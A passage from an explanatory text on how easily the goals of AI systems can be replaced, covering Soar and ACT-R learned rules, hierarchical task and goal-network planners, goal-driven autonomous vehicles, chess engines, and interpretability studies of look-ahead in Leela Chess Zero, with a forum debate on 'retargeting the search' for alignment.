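Now someone asks for the opposite tower, with C on top, B in the middle and A at the bottom. In the explicit version they edit the goal entry, and in the implicit version they edit the success rule. They then put all the blocks back on the table and run both programs:

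| Move | Explicit goal | Implicit goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B onto A, found by look-ahead | B onto C, chosen by a learned rule |
| 2 | C onto B, found by look-ahead | A onto B, chosen by a learned rule |
| 3 | None: the new tower is complete | A onto the table, the only legal move |
| 4 | | A onto B, chosen by a learned rule |

In the explicit version, the goal entry no longer matches the old rules' condition, so they do not fire. Soar reaches an impasse, looks ahead with the new goal and finds the right moves, if it again tries the useful ones first. In the implicit version, the old rules still fire. The program rebuilds the old tower, takes A off because it can do nothing else, puts A back, and repeats this forever. The programmer correctly changed the only rule that states the goal, but the program never uses the new success rule to choose a move because it never reaches an impasse.

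The same edit would have worked before the implicit version learned anything. Practice copied the consequences of the old goal into rules that choose moves, and changing the success rule does not change those rules. The learned rules are now habits in the animal psychologist's sense, because the program keeps making the moves even though their outcome is no longer the goal.

### Learned rules that work for a new goal

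With a newer version of Soar, the explicit version can reuse a learned rule after the goal changes instead of starting again. Up to version 9.4, Soar turned only its internal labels for objects into variables and left other values unchanged, so the learned rules would contain the letters A, B and C from the goal entry, as in the trace. Version 9.6 also turns such values into variables if the original rules did not require particular ones. Soar would then learn something like "if the goal entry reads x, y, z and all three blocks are clear on the table, moving y onto z is best". When the entry changes to "C, B, A", this rule correctly chooses B onto A without any look-ahead. The upgrade does not help the implicit version, because its success rule names the three blocks.

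*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes learned rules that carry over to new goals in the Eight Puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles in a 3 by 3 frame. The program tested whether a tile was in its desired place, but not which number was on it, so the rules it learned also worked for other arrangements of the tiles, as long as the gap ended up in the centre. Two more rules were enough to handle goals with the gap elsewhere. Soar needed 61 rules to cover a table of 35 macros from an earlier special-purpose program, though a person had to guide the searches because Soar was too slow to complete them alone.

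This success depended on how the program represented the board. The earlier program listed the position of the gap, then of tile 1, then of tile 2, and so on. With that format, Soar could not have looked up a tile's position without also testing its number, so the learned rules would have applied only to particular tiles.

### How an explicit goal can drop out

An explicit goal entry does not guarantee that the learned rules will test it. By default, chunking leaves out the reasons for preferring one operator to another within a substate, on the assumption that preferences speed up the search but don't affect whether its result is correct. Soar's documentation warns that this assumption is false for some programs. For example, a success rule might accept any three-block tower, while a separate rule uses the goal entry to guide the look-ahead towards the right one. The learned rule would then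 omit the goal, unless the programmer turned on an option to include these reasons.

The goal can also be left out of a learned rule's conditions if Soar recalls it from long-term memory while working in a substate, because Soar treats the recalled information as part of the substate. The documentation recommends this technique for agents that learn from instructions, since a rule that required the instruction to be in working memory would apply only if someone repeated the instruction every time. But if the instruction specifies a goal, and someone later changes that goal in long-term memory, an agent that has already learned the rule may keep following the old goal. The documentation advises programmers to make the rules also test matching facts in the higher state, which limits the problem if those facts change with the goal.

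Soar can also learn numerical preferences from rewards, which together form a value function. Laird's example is a robot that learns when to turn and when to move forward as it approaches an object it is meant to pick up. Its rules test the object's distance and direction, so they could still be useful if the robot had to fetch a different object, but not if the programmer started to reward it for keeping away from objects.

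Programmers can use one command to list the rules Soar has learned and another to trace a rule back to the reasoning behind it. If they delete the rules that reflect the old goal, Soar will look ahead again and pursue the new one, but it will lose the speed it gained from practice.

### The goal buffer in ACT-R

Laird describes ACT-R as more concerned than Soar with modelling human thought and its connections to the brain. It has separate modules for vision, movement, memory and goals, and its rules communicate with them through buffers. The *ACT-R 6.0 Tutorial* explains that each buffer can hold one chunk at a time and that one buffer holds the current goal. In ACT-R, a chunk is an item of information, not a learned rule. Anyone who wants to change the current goal therefore knows where to find it. But that buffer cannot hold a main goal and a separate subgoal at once, so a model that switches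 to a subgoal has to keep the main goal somewhere else, such as in long-term memory.

ACT-R learns new rules by production compilation, which merges two rules that fire one after the other. If the first rule asks memory for a fact and the second uses the answer, the merged rule has the fact built in and skips the retrieval. Suppose one rule applies when the goal is to build the tower A, B, C, and asks memory for the first move. The next rule carries out whatever move memory returns. After practice, ACT-R merges them into "if the goal is to build the tower A, B, C, move B onto C". This rule still tests the goal buffer, so it will not fire if someone puts a different tower in the buffer.

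The result is different if the goal buffer contains only "build the tower that the customer ordered" and the order itself is stored as a fact in memory. The merged rule then reads "if the goal is to build the tower that the customer ordered, move B onto C". When the customer changes the order, the goal buffer stays the same and the rule still fires. As with instructions in Soar, the model has built information from memory into a rule that no longer checks that memory.

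A new rule in Soar can take effect at once, but in ACT-R a merged rule usually has to compete with the rules it came from, and ACT-R chooses it more often as it keeps re-creating it. If someone changes the customer's order after a few trials, the model may therefore build the new tower, but after long practice it may keep building the old one despite the same change.

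## Hierarchical planners: task recipes and goal networks

Soar and ACT-R build shortcuts from experience, whereas the programmer of a hierarchical planner writes them by hand, as recipes that break a large job into smaller ones. A recipe can refer to activities ("travel to Madrid") or to conditions ("be in Madrid"). Both may lead to the same plan, but only the condition is a goal that an outsider could replace.

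### A journey planned from task recipes

A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner starts with a list of tasks to carry out. A primitive task is an action, such as taking a flight. A compound task is only a name, such as "travel", and the planner needs at least one method for it, which lists subtasks and the conditions under which the method applies. Nau (2025), in *HTN Representation and Planning*, introduces the idea with a trip to a distant place. A planner that knows only about vehicles and routes has to consider a great many combinations, but an experienced traveller has a recipe: buy a ticket, get to the local airport, fly, and travel on from the other airport. With another recipe for short trips, a programmer might write:

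```
Task: travel(person, from, to)

Method by-taxi
  Preconditions: from and to are in the same city
  Subtasks: call-taxi(person, from)
            ride(person, from, to)
            pay-driver(person)

Method by-air
  Preconditions: from and to are in different cities,
                 a is the airport for from,
                 b is the airport for to
  Subtasks: buy-ticket(person, a, b)
            travel(person, from, a)
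            fly(person, a, b)
            travel(person, b, to)
```

Suppose that Rosa lives in Leeds and the task is travel(Rosa, home, Madrid office). The planner works through its list like this:

1. Take the first task on the list.
2. If it is primitive, add the action to the plan and update the record of the state.
3. If it is compound, choose a method whose preconditions hold and put its subtasks in the task's place.
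4. Repeat until the list is empty. If nothing applies, go back and try another method.

Here the planner uses by-air for the whole journey and by-taxi for the legs at each end. The finished plan has eight actions: one to buy the ticket, three for the taxi in Leeds, one for the flight, and three for the taxi in Madrid.

None of these methods includes the condition that Rosa should end up at the office. A human reader infers it from the word "travel". If the programmer forgot the last subtask of by-air, the planner would return a five-action plan that leaves Rosa at Madrid airport, and would count the task as done. If Rosa were already at the office, the planner would order a taxi from the office to the office, unless the programmer had added a method for the case where nothing needs doing.

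Sending Rosa to Lisbon instead is easy, because the destination is an argument of the task. A new purpose takes more work. If the user wants a signed contract to be in Madrid, no matter who carries it, the programmer has to invent a task such as "deliver" and write methods for it, although these can use "travel" as a subtask. In *Hierarchical Goal Networks for Adaptive AI Systems*, Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues compare HTN methods to a cooking recipe that explains how to prepare a dish without listing the ingredients. Task names don't have to correspond to anything in the state of the world.

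### What went wrong with tasks

The researchers who defined HTN planning formally in the 1990s saw this looseness as an advantage, since it lets a planner express problems that a classical planner cannot. One of them, Dana Nau, later helped to list the trouble it had caused. Shivashankar, Kuter and Nau (2011), in *Hierarchical Goal Network Planning*, describe three difficulties:

- **Correctness.** Programmers find it hard to tell whether a set of methods really solves the problem they have in mind. The organisers of the 2000 International Planning Competition disqualified the HTN planner SHOP because its team's methods for the card game Freecell contained an error, and SHOP sometimes returned plans that did not solve the game.
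- **Undone conditions.** A programmer may represent a goal with two parts as two tasks in a row. The planner can then complete the second task in a way that undoes the first, and still report success.
- **Too many names.** A method that always achieves ten conditions would also serve anyone who wanted only some of them. But an HTN planner needs a separate task for each combination, and ten conditions have 1,023.

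Their remedy, the hierarchical goal network (HGN), keeps the recipes but replaces tasks with goals. A method lists subgoals, which are conditions of the same kind as the goals in a PDDL file. The last subgoal is the condition the method achieves. The air-travel method becomes "have a ticket, be at the local airport, be at the other airport, be at the destination". A method or action is relevant to a goal if its result makes at least one part of the goal true and contradicts no other part. The planner can therefore identify recipes that might help without needing names to match.

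The algorithm, first called GNP and later GDP, keeps a stack of goals. If the top goal already holds, the planner removes it. Otherwise it chooses an action or method that is relevant to that goal and possible in the current state. It applies an action in its model of the world, or puts a method's subgoals on top of the stack. The original goal stays underneath, so the planner checks it again after dealing with the subgoals. Suppose the goal is for Rosa to be at the office. If she is already there, the plan is empty. If a method leaves her at the airport, the goal is still on the stack and the planner keeps planning.

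### What the experiments compared

In *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning* (2012), Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues tested GDP against SHOP2, a successor of SHOP, and the classical planner FF in five domains. In most domains, GDP and SHOP2 took similar times and produced plans of similar length, but GDP's recipes and other domain knowledge took 1,120 Lisp symbols in total, compared with 2,138 for SHOP2. The team used size as a stand-in for the effort of writing the recipes because a proper test would have needed many equally trained programmers. One domain, Depots, accounts for 919 of the 1,018 symbols saved, and in the Towers of Hanoi, GDP's goal-based version was nearly twice as long as SHOP2's task-based one.

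Stated goals also let a planner compute a heuristic, as FF does. One test used a route-finding domain with three cities and a recipe that amounted to "to reach a place, first reach one of its neighbours". GDP and SHOP2 could solve only the smallest problems, with ten locations per city. GDP with a simplified form of FF's heuristic solved every problem, up to a hundred locations per city, and FF solved those with up to sixty. The heuristic is computed from the conditions a method is supposed to achieve, which an HTN task does not specify.

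These experiments show that one set of goal recipes can serve many goals of the same kind, such as different destinations for different packages. They do not include a goal for which nobody had written recipes, and GDP can fail on such a goal even when a solution exists. Suppose Rosa and the contract are in Leeds, and the user asks for the contract to be at the Madrid office. The planner has actions for picking up the contract and handing it over. Rosa cannot yet hand it over in Madrid, which would achieve the goal. She can pick it up, but that achieves no part of the goal. The travel methods move only Rosa. GDP therefore finds no action or method that is both relevant and possible, and reports failure. The user has replaced the goal correctly, but the planner needs another method, with the subgoals of getting the contract, being at the destination, and having the contract there.

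A later planner, GoDeL, keeps searching where GDP fails. According to *Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2013), it tries the methods first and then looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every solution. If a package has to go to another city and the planner has methods only for trucks within a city, it can still infer that the package must reach the airport, and use a truck method for that part. If landmarks don't help either, GoDeL tries any possible action, including ones with no visible connection to the goal.

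This fallback keeps the planner from failing outright, but it works much less well than good recipes. In Depots, GoDeL with a complete set of methods solved problems of every size tested, up to 80 packages. With a single method it solved problems with up to 32 packages, and LAMA, a classical planner that uses no methods, solved problems with up to 16. So if an outsider gives such a planner a goal that its recipes don't cover, it will probably pursue the new goal less competently than the old one.

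### Tasks and goals in one planner

Programmers can also combine the two kinds of recipe. *GTPyhop* (Nau, 2021) describes a planner whose to-do list can mix actions, tasks and goals freely. Task methods specify how to carry out tasks, goal methods specify how to achieve goals, and either kind can add items of any type to the list.

Nau's slides include a goal method for the blocks world that takes the desired arrangement as an input. The method picks a clear block that can go straight to its final position or, if there is none, a block to move out of the way to the table. It then adds two tasks to the list, "take" and "put", followed by the whole goal again. The tasks have no stated purpose, but the planner checks the arrangement after each pair and continues until no block needs to move. If a user asks for a different tower, the same method chooses different blocks, because it compares the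 current positions with whatever goal it receives. A programmer can thus keep the convenience of task recipes and still be able to change the planner's goal.

In terms of the problems they can solve, neither format has an advantage. Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Planning*, define goal-task networks, which contain both tasks and goals, and prove that a program can translate every such problem into an ordinary HTN problem with exactly the same plans. For a goal such as "Rosa is at the office", the translation invents a task name and gives it several methods:

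- If Rosa is at the office, stop.
- For each action relevant to the goal, do that action and then return to this task.
- For each goal method relevant to the goal, follow its steps and then return to this task.

After translation, the goal becomes the stopping condition of one method, but the choice of the other methods also depends on it. If someone changes only the stopping condition, to "Rosa is in the warehouse", the planner will keep using recipes selected for the office. Changing the original goal and translating again avoids this problem. Two planners can therefore produce identical plans for every problem and still differ in how easily an outsider can replace their goals. Alford and colleagues do not recommend planning with the translated version, because it obscures the meaning of the goals and makes it harder to check the domain for errors and to use some heuristics.

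Shivashankar and colleagues also translate in the opposite direction, turning tasks with a fixed order into goals. For each task, they create a fact that means "this task is finished" and an artificial action that makes it true. The result has the format of a goal network, but the goal "travel is finished" contains no more information about where Rosa should be than the task did. An entry labelled "goal" is therefore useful for retargeting only if it describes the outcome that somebody wants.

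### Systems that replace their own goals

So far, the user has set the goal and the planner has left it alone. An autonomous vehicle that is out of contact for weeks may need to change its goal by itself. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, presented an agent called ARTUE that does this with an HTN planner inside it. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, sets out the procedure, which runs while the agent carries out a plan:

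1. Compare what the sensors report with what the plan predicted.
2. If they differ, look for an explanation.
3. Use the explanation to formulate a new goal, if one seems necessary.
4. Choose which of the pending goals to give to the planner.

Aha's group installed an agent of this type in a small underwater vehicle. An operator gave it three goals: go to a starting point, survey an area, and return. During the survey, a simulated ship came near. Its engine noise was unexpected but did not by itself lead to a new goal. If the ship also sent out sonar pings, the agent inferred that it was hostile, and a rule produced a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. When the pings stopped, the vehicle resumed its survey. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials in the water with the real vehicle and a simulated ship.

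Both the operator and the agent's own rules can change the active goal in this system. If an outsider overwrites it with "stay here", the agent will keep that goal only until the next ping, when the rules will again produce the goal of retreating and rank it first. To make the change last, the outsider also has to edit the rules that create and rank goals. The same applies to an air-combat agent that Aha describes, which changes its active goal when a human pilot commands it to, but also when it achieves the goal, expects to fail, or sees a better opportunity.

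In the original scheme, the choice between goals happens outside the planner. Shivashankar and colleagues would move it inside, since the best way to choose between two goals is often to plan for both and compare the results.

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, go further and argue that a separate system for choosing goals is unnecessary. Their simulated navy ship has one fixed goal, to minimise cost. Each move costs 1. Damage to the navy ship costs 10 and its loss costs 40, while the costs for a cargo ship are 20 and 80. The navy ship cannot see submarines until they are next to it, so the planner imagines 30 possible situations, plans five steps ahead in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. The ship patrols around the cargo ships although nobody gave it a goal or rule to patrol. In one run it stayed still to save the cost of moving because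 it believed there were no submarines, and it changed its behaviour after an attack on two cargo ships.

Over 200 random worlds, this planner did better than fixed patrols and simple reactions, and worse only than a version that could see every submarine. The comparison did not include ARTUE, and the grid was much simpler than the navy simulation, so the experiment does not show which design is better in general. But it does show that an agent can seem to switch goals while its real goal stays the same. This ship's program has no "patrol" goal for an outsider to delete. To stop the ship from protecting cargo, an outsider would have to change the penalty for losing it.

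### The outermost goal and its subgoals

A hierarchical planner contains many goals at once, and an outsider has to change the right one. Suppose that GDP is planning Rosa's trip and has just bought the ticket. From top to bottom, the stack contains:

1. Rosa is at Leeds airport.
2. Rosa is at Madrid airport.
3. Rosa is at the Madrid office (the last subgoal of the air-travel method).
4. Rosa is at the Madrid office (the user's original goal).

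As in STRIPS, changing only the original goal leaves the old subgoals in place, so Rosa would fly to Madrid, visit the office there and then travel on to Lisbon. If someone changes the planner so that every goal it receives becomes "Rosa is at the Lisbon office", the subgoal of getting to the airport is also replaced with the whole journey, and the planner loops. The outsider has to replace the original goal, discard the subgoals that came from it, and let the planner choose new ones.

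Shah raised this problem after Wentworth explained that the proposal to retarget the search concerns systems that call a general search on many different problems. Shah asked whether engineers would remove the part that decides, from moment to moment, which problem the search should work on, and replace it with a fixed concept such as "human values". If that would not cripple the AI, Shah wondered, why would training not already have done the same with a fixed concept of reward?

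Wentworth answered that engineers should retarget only the "outermost call" and let the search keep calling itself on subproblems. This would not cripple the system, because it could still set itself subgoals such as reaching an airport. The answer does not explain why training would leave the outermost goal in a form that engineers can easily replace.

For hand-built planners, the answer to Shah's question depends on the design. GDP selects subgoals by comparing its methods with the current goal, so a new outermost goal automatically leads to new subgoals, as far as its methods allow. An HTN planner looks up subtasks by name, so it can't break down a newly named task that has no methods. In the underwater vehicle, rules outside the planner set the planner's outermost goal, and they would soon replace a goal that engineers had changed only in the planner.

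Shah also asked whether engineers could retarget an adult human if they could read and edit the person's brain, and expected that they could not. Wentworth thought they basically could, although the result would be quite different from a normal human. People already take on all sorts of jobs and work out how to do them, which suggests they have a search process that accepts new targets. In Wentworth's view, most people rarely use this search and otherwise rely on stored habits and answers, whereas someone whose search had one hardwired target would pursue it single-mindedly.

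Jobs are good evidence that people can adopt new subgoals. They are weaker evidence that people's outermost goal can change, since an employee usually takes on a task for something else, such as a salary, and may drop it if the salary stops. To change that goal, an edit to the brain would have to reach whatever makes the person accept or abandon tasks, if a single thing does.

By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that a search that calls itself is a plausible design, but was unsure where such a system would keep its concepts. That could make it hard to insert a new target. Shah had doubts about retargeting both humans and trained systems because Shah expected search to play only a minor role in what they do.

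## Chess programs: search specialised for winning

A chess program has one goal, to win, and programmers have specialised nearly everything around its search to serve that goal. An outsider can still change the goal by editing some code, but much of the program's strength will not carry over to the new goal. Some neural networks also play strong chess without a search program, and it is much less clear whether any part of such a network contains the goal.

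### One tree, two evaluations

A chess program searches a game tree, which branches into the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. It can rarely follow the branches to the end of the game. Instead it stops at some depth and scores each position there with an evaluation function, e(s), which estimates how well White is doing. It then works backwards by a rule called minimax:

- V(s) = e(s) where the search stops
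- V(s) = the highest V among the next positions, if White is to move
- V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions, if Black is to move

Suppose that White can attack or defend, Black has two replies to each, and the search stops after those replies. The usual evaluation function estimates White's advantage, counting a pawn as 1. Someone who wants White to finish the game with as many pawns as possible replaces that function with one that counts White's pawns.

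| White's move | Black's reply | White's advantage | White's pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Block | +2 | 7 |
| Attack | Capture | +4 | 4 |
| Defend | Advance | −3 | 6 |
| Defend | Exchange | +1 | 5 |

With the usual evaluation, attacking guarantees White a score of +2 and defending only −3, so the program attacks. With the pawn count, attacking guarantees four pawns and defending five, so it defends. The search code and the rules of chess are the same in both cases.

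However, the minimax search code also assumes that Black will pick whatever reply is worst for White, which is right when both players want to win. If Black still wants to win, Black will answer the attack by blocking, because that holds White to +2, and White will keep seven pawns. Black will answer the defence by advancing, which leaves White with six. Attacking would therefore have been better for White's pawns too. To retarget the program properly, the programmer must also give Black a separate evaluation function.

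Programs save time by skipping parts of the tree. In alpha-beta pruning, for example, a program may have calculated that attacking guarantees +2. If it then finds a reply to defending that gives −3, it skips the other reply, because defending is already worse than attacking. This shortcut is valid for any evaluation function, although it saves nothing with the pawn counts above.

### Stockfish and the pawns

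A commenter on Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search used the chess engine Stockfish to argue that the best systems for a task will be hard to retarget. Stockfish combines a search that could serve any goal with heuristics that are useful only for winning. If someone changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, those heuristics could no longer guide the search.

The evaluation function would be the most obvious loss. A plain pawn count would be a poor substitute because it includes pawns that are about to be captured. A good substitute would have to predict which pawns will survive to the end of the game, and nobody has spent decades refining such a function.

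Programmers would also have to recompute the endgame tables, as with the stored distances for the 15-puzzle. These tables list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, but a result of "White wins" doesn't show how many pawns White can keep.

Some pruning rules also depend on the goal. Null-move pruning is a quick way to guess that a position is not worth examining. Suppose Black already has a way to hold White to +2, and the search reaches another position with White to move. The program skips White's turn, which the rules of chess do not allow, and searches from there to a reduced depth. If White still gets +5, an actual move would almost certainly do at least as well. Black would therefore avoid this position, so the program stops searching it.

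The guess depends on the assumption that moving is better than passing. This is false in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse for the player to move. White might be at +5 after an imaginary pass but lose after any real move, so the program would wrongly discard the position. Zugzwang is most common near the end of a game, so programs often turn the rule off when a player has only a king and pawns, or few pieces of any kind.

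A player who cares only about keeping pawns might often prefer to pass, because when every pawn is protected, moving a piece may leave one undefended. The rule could then fail in the middle of the game, with plenty of pieces on the board, where the usual precautions do not apply.

The commenter added that equally good heuristics for the new goal might not exist, and that finding them would probably take a separate learning process. The commenter also expected heuristics to make a system many times faster. For example, a sorting method that exploits the structure of the problem is vastly faster than shuffling a list at random until it is in order.

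### What carries over to a new game

DeepMind's AlphaZero supports one half of the Stockfish argument, that search is general. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that AlphaZero used the same search algorithm, training method and network architecture for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its designers changed only the network's input and output layers for each game, but they had to train it separately for each one.

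AlphaZero's network takes a position s and computes

(p, v) = f(s)

where p gives a probability for each move and v is the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program runs many simulated lines of play. It uses p to decide which moves to try first and v to judge the positions it reaches, and finally plays the move it has tried most often. The rules for scoring a finished game state the goal, but through training the goal also shapes both p and v.

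In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained the program on nine variants of chess. Most change which moves are legal, but one changes the goal by counting stalemate as a win for the player who forces it. The team trained a new network from scratch for each variant, for a million steps, with the same settings. They thought it reasonable to assume that the programs were about equally strong, but had no established opponents to test them against. The same search can evidently work with a somewhat different goal if the network learns that goal from the start.

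A network trained for the old goal can fail completely under a new one. In the board game Hex, the player who connects two opposite sides of the board wins, and in misère Hex that player loses. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) used a network trained on ordinary Hex to guide a search under the misère rules. The search scored finished games correctly but lost all 300 games against the same kind of search with a network trained on misère Hex. Reversing the sign of v would probably not have been enough, because the network had learned who would win if both players were trying to connect.

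In this case, the network's knowledge carried over to larger boards but not to the opposite goal. The same network, trained on an 11 by 11 board, won every game on 13 by 13 and 19 by 19 boards against networks trained on those sizes, although those opponents had fewer rounds of training because games on large boards take longer.

The old network was still useful as a starting point. After 20 hours of further training on misère Hex, it won 98% of its games against a network trained only on misère Hex for 20 hours. But a network that had started on the 19 by 19 board won only 3% after the same retraining. Soemers and colleagues' results support the Stockfish argument that a new goal requires new learning, but they also show that this learning can sometimes start from an existing network.

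### Does a retargeted system have to be the best?

Another commenter replied that the Stockfish argument sets too high a standard. Humans can set out to build large cubes of iron, even though they are much better at seeking status. Similarly, an AI system retargeted to human values might pursue them inefficiently but well enough. The first commenter answered that even moderate competition would make this inefficiency a serious problem, because unmodified systems might outperform retargeted ones by roughly as much as modern neural networks outperform the methods they replaced.

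Much of this disagreement is about whether a retargeted system would have to compete with unmodified ones. The more optimistic commenter expected that engineers who had the tools to retarget one AI system could retarget all the ones that mattered, so there would be no unmodified rivals to lose to. A third commenter suggested that the tools would be valuable even if retargeting failed. If engineers could see what goal a system was searching for, they could restart and adjust its training until the right goal appeared.

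The Hex experiment measures only how well a retargeted program plays against a specialist. A retargeted program that loses every game to a specialist might still beat most other opponents. For chess, a fair test of "good enough" would compare how many pawns a retargeted Stockfish and an engine built to keep pawns each keep against ordinary opponents.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

Stockfish's programmers can at least see which parts of their code depend on winning. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, also uses a tree search, but its network can choose moves without one by processing the position once and giving a probability for every legal move. Playing this way, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Whatever the network uses in place of a search is somewhere in its 109 million learned numbers.

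*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela's network represents future moves and uses them. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move, then removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's is the third.

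The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes resampling fairly easy to interpret. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a corrupted version by changing one piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice of move but little effect on the weaker network's, because a change that a simple rule of thumb could detect would probably affect both. Then, one square at a time, they replaced the square's activations at one layer in the original puzzle with those from the corrupted version.

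In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential square in each puzzle, apart from the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to about 37%.

They also found one way that information about the future move reaches the current decision. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information between squares, and each has 4,096 weights for a given position, one for each ordered pair of squares. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's target back to the first move's target. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the weight for that pair to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095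 to zero had a much smaller effect.

A probe that read the network's activations predicted the third move correctly in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues looked for only one line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they suggest might be called search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied this with 609 puzzles in which Leela was undecided between two good first moves. Disrupting a square from one line made Leela more likely to choose the other. This often worked even with the square of the third move, two turns ahead. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe could read the seventh only poorly.

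In an interview by Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner described an informal test that points to the same conclusion. It used a few positions in which two different first moves lead to checkmate. When the researchers disrupted the network's information about one of the moves, the network still rated the position as winning. When they disrupted both, the rating fell by more than the two separate effects combined. One would expect this if the network takes the better of two options, but the team did not turn the test into a full experiment or publish it.

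### Multi-move patterns or search?

One critic of the 2024 study argued that all its evidence fits a network that has memorised patterns several moves long. A strong player may recognise "knight sacrifice, pawn takes, rook mates" at a glance. Such a pattern includes the squares that pieces will need to reach later, so those squares would affect the network's output and a probe could read the future moves from it. Unlike a search procedure, which also works on unfamiliar positions, a network that relies on patterns needs training on many similar examples.

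To test this, the critic gave Leela 1,895 problems by chess composers, who like positions that rarely come up in real games. Each problem had only one winning move. Leela chose it in slightly more than half of them, and did better on long checkmates than on short ones, although long ones take more calculation. On checkmate problems where it chose the right move, it put the chance of winning at only about 40%, compared with about 30% where it chose wrongly, so its estimates did not suggest that it had calculated the win.

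One of the study's researchers replied that the problems may have been so hard that Leela often got the first move right partly by luck. The researchers had tried to rule this out by removing puzzles that the weaker network could solve. But the one who replied agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

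Cruz's results give some support to both planning and pattern matching. L12H12 responds to certain arrangements of target squares in much the same way whether they involve the first three moves or later ones, which would make sense if the network applied a general procedure at different depths. But the head responds strongly to some arrangements and hardly at all to others, and it matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

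The studies show that Leela's network represents specific future moves and that these representations influence its choice, but not that it generates possible lines and compares them against a goal. Changing the goal by editing a separate part requires such a procedure. In a pattern like "knight sacrifice, pawn takes, rook mates", the goal of winning is already built into the choice of move. An outsider who wanted the network to preserve pawns instead of winning would have to change every such pattern.

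The critic also suggested training Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. If the network has a general look-ahead procedure, it should adapt quickly to this new goal. The researcher expected it to learn faster than a network trained from scratch, but mostly because of patterns it had already learned, so even faster learning might not settle whether it has such a procedure.

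### When the network finds the move and plays another

A chess network's look-ahead procedure may find the winning move without determining which move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move, but the final output was a different one. The winning move usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move.

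Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the 2024 tests, the square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In 97% of cases, the network's value output, which corresponds to AlphaZero's v, gave the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose.

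The researchers suspected that the later layers were generally biased toward safe play. They computed the direction in activation space that would most increase the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and steered the thirteenth layer the opposite way. The steered network chose the right move in 71.7% of a separate set of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering corrected 519 failures and introduced 129 new ones.

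This steering changes what Leela's network favours, but it does not retarget the network. The edited network played less cautiously and solved more puzzles, so it pursued its old goal more successfully. The preference for safety is closer to a habit that usually helps but sometimes gets in the way. The experiment also suggests that if engineers found the look-ahead procedure and gave it a new goal, the later layers might still override the moves it found.

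### Has anyone found Leela's goal?

None of these studies located a goal in Leela's network or made the network pursue a different one. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that subtracting the direction found by the probe often harmed Leela's play, but that other changes to the activations could do similar damage. The team had no results in which adding a direction made Leela choose a specific different move. Even that would have changed Leela's plan rather than its goal, since the new move could still be an attempt to win.

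A newer Leela network, BT4, may contain the closest thing anyone has found to a representation of winning. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's computation into many small features, each active in particular circumstances. One feature near the end of the network is active mostly when the network predicts a win, and another when it predicts a loss. These features track how well the game is going, not what counts as success. Forcing the first feature on might make the network overestimate its chances, which would change its belief about the position rather than its goal.

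Lin and colleagues also found that the features that matter most for the network's first choice of move are largely different from those that matter most for its second. The two sets of up to a hundred features overlapped by only 7% on average. This suggests that the network assesses different moves mostly in parallel, and is not by itself evidence of one place where the network judges them all by a common standard.

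Leela's network may have no separate part that holds its goal. It learned from games in which both sides always wanted to win, so it never needed a part that could hold a different goal. Resampling between chess positions could not reveal such a part even if it existed. The original and corrupted positions differ by a piece, but the goal is the same in both, so copying activations from one to the other cannot replace the goal. To look for a goal with this method, researchers need a network that has learned to pursue more than one.

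## Learned planners built with a goal input

Some designers train a network on many goals and give it the current goal as an input, along with information about its surroundings. An outsider therefore knows where to put a new goal, as with the goal line in a PDDL file. But the network may not have learned enough to pursue the new goal well, or may have learned to ignore the goal input.

### Goal-conditioned policies

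A goal-conditioned policy π(s, g) takes a goal g as well as the state s, so the same network can choose different actions in the same state for different goals. To train the delivery robot this way, designers would pick a random destination for each delivery, feed its coordinates to the network and reward the robot for arriving there. They can add the same input to the value function, so that V(s, g) estimates the future reward from s when the goal is g. If a user changes g, the values change too, unlike those of the robot that learned only to reach G.

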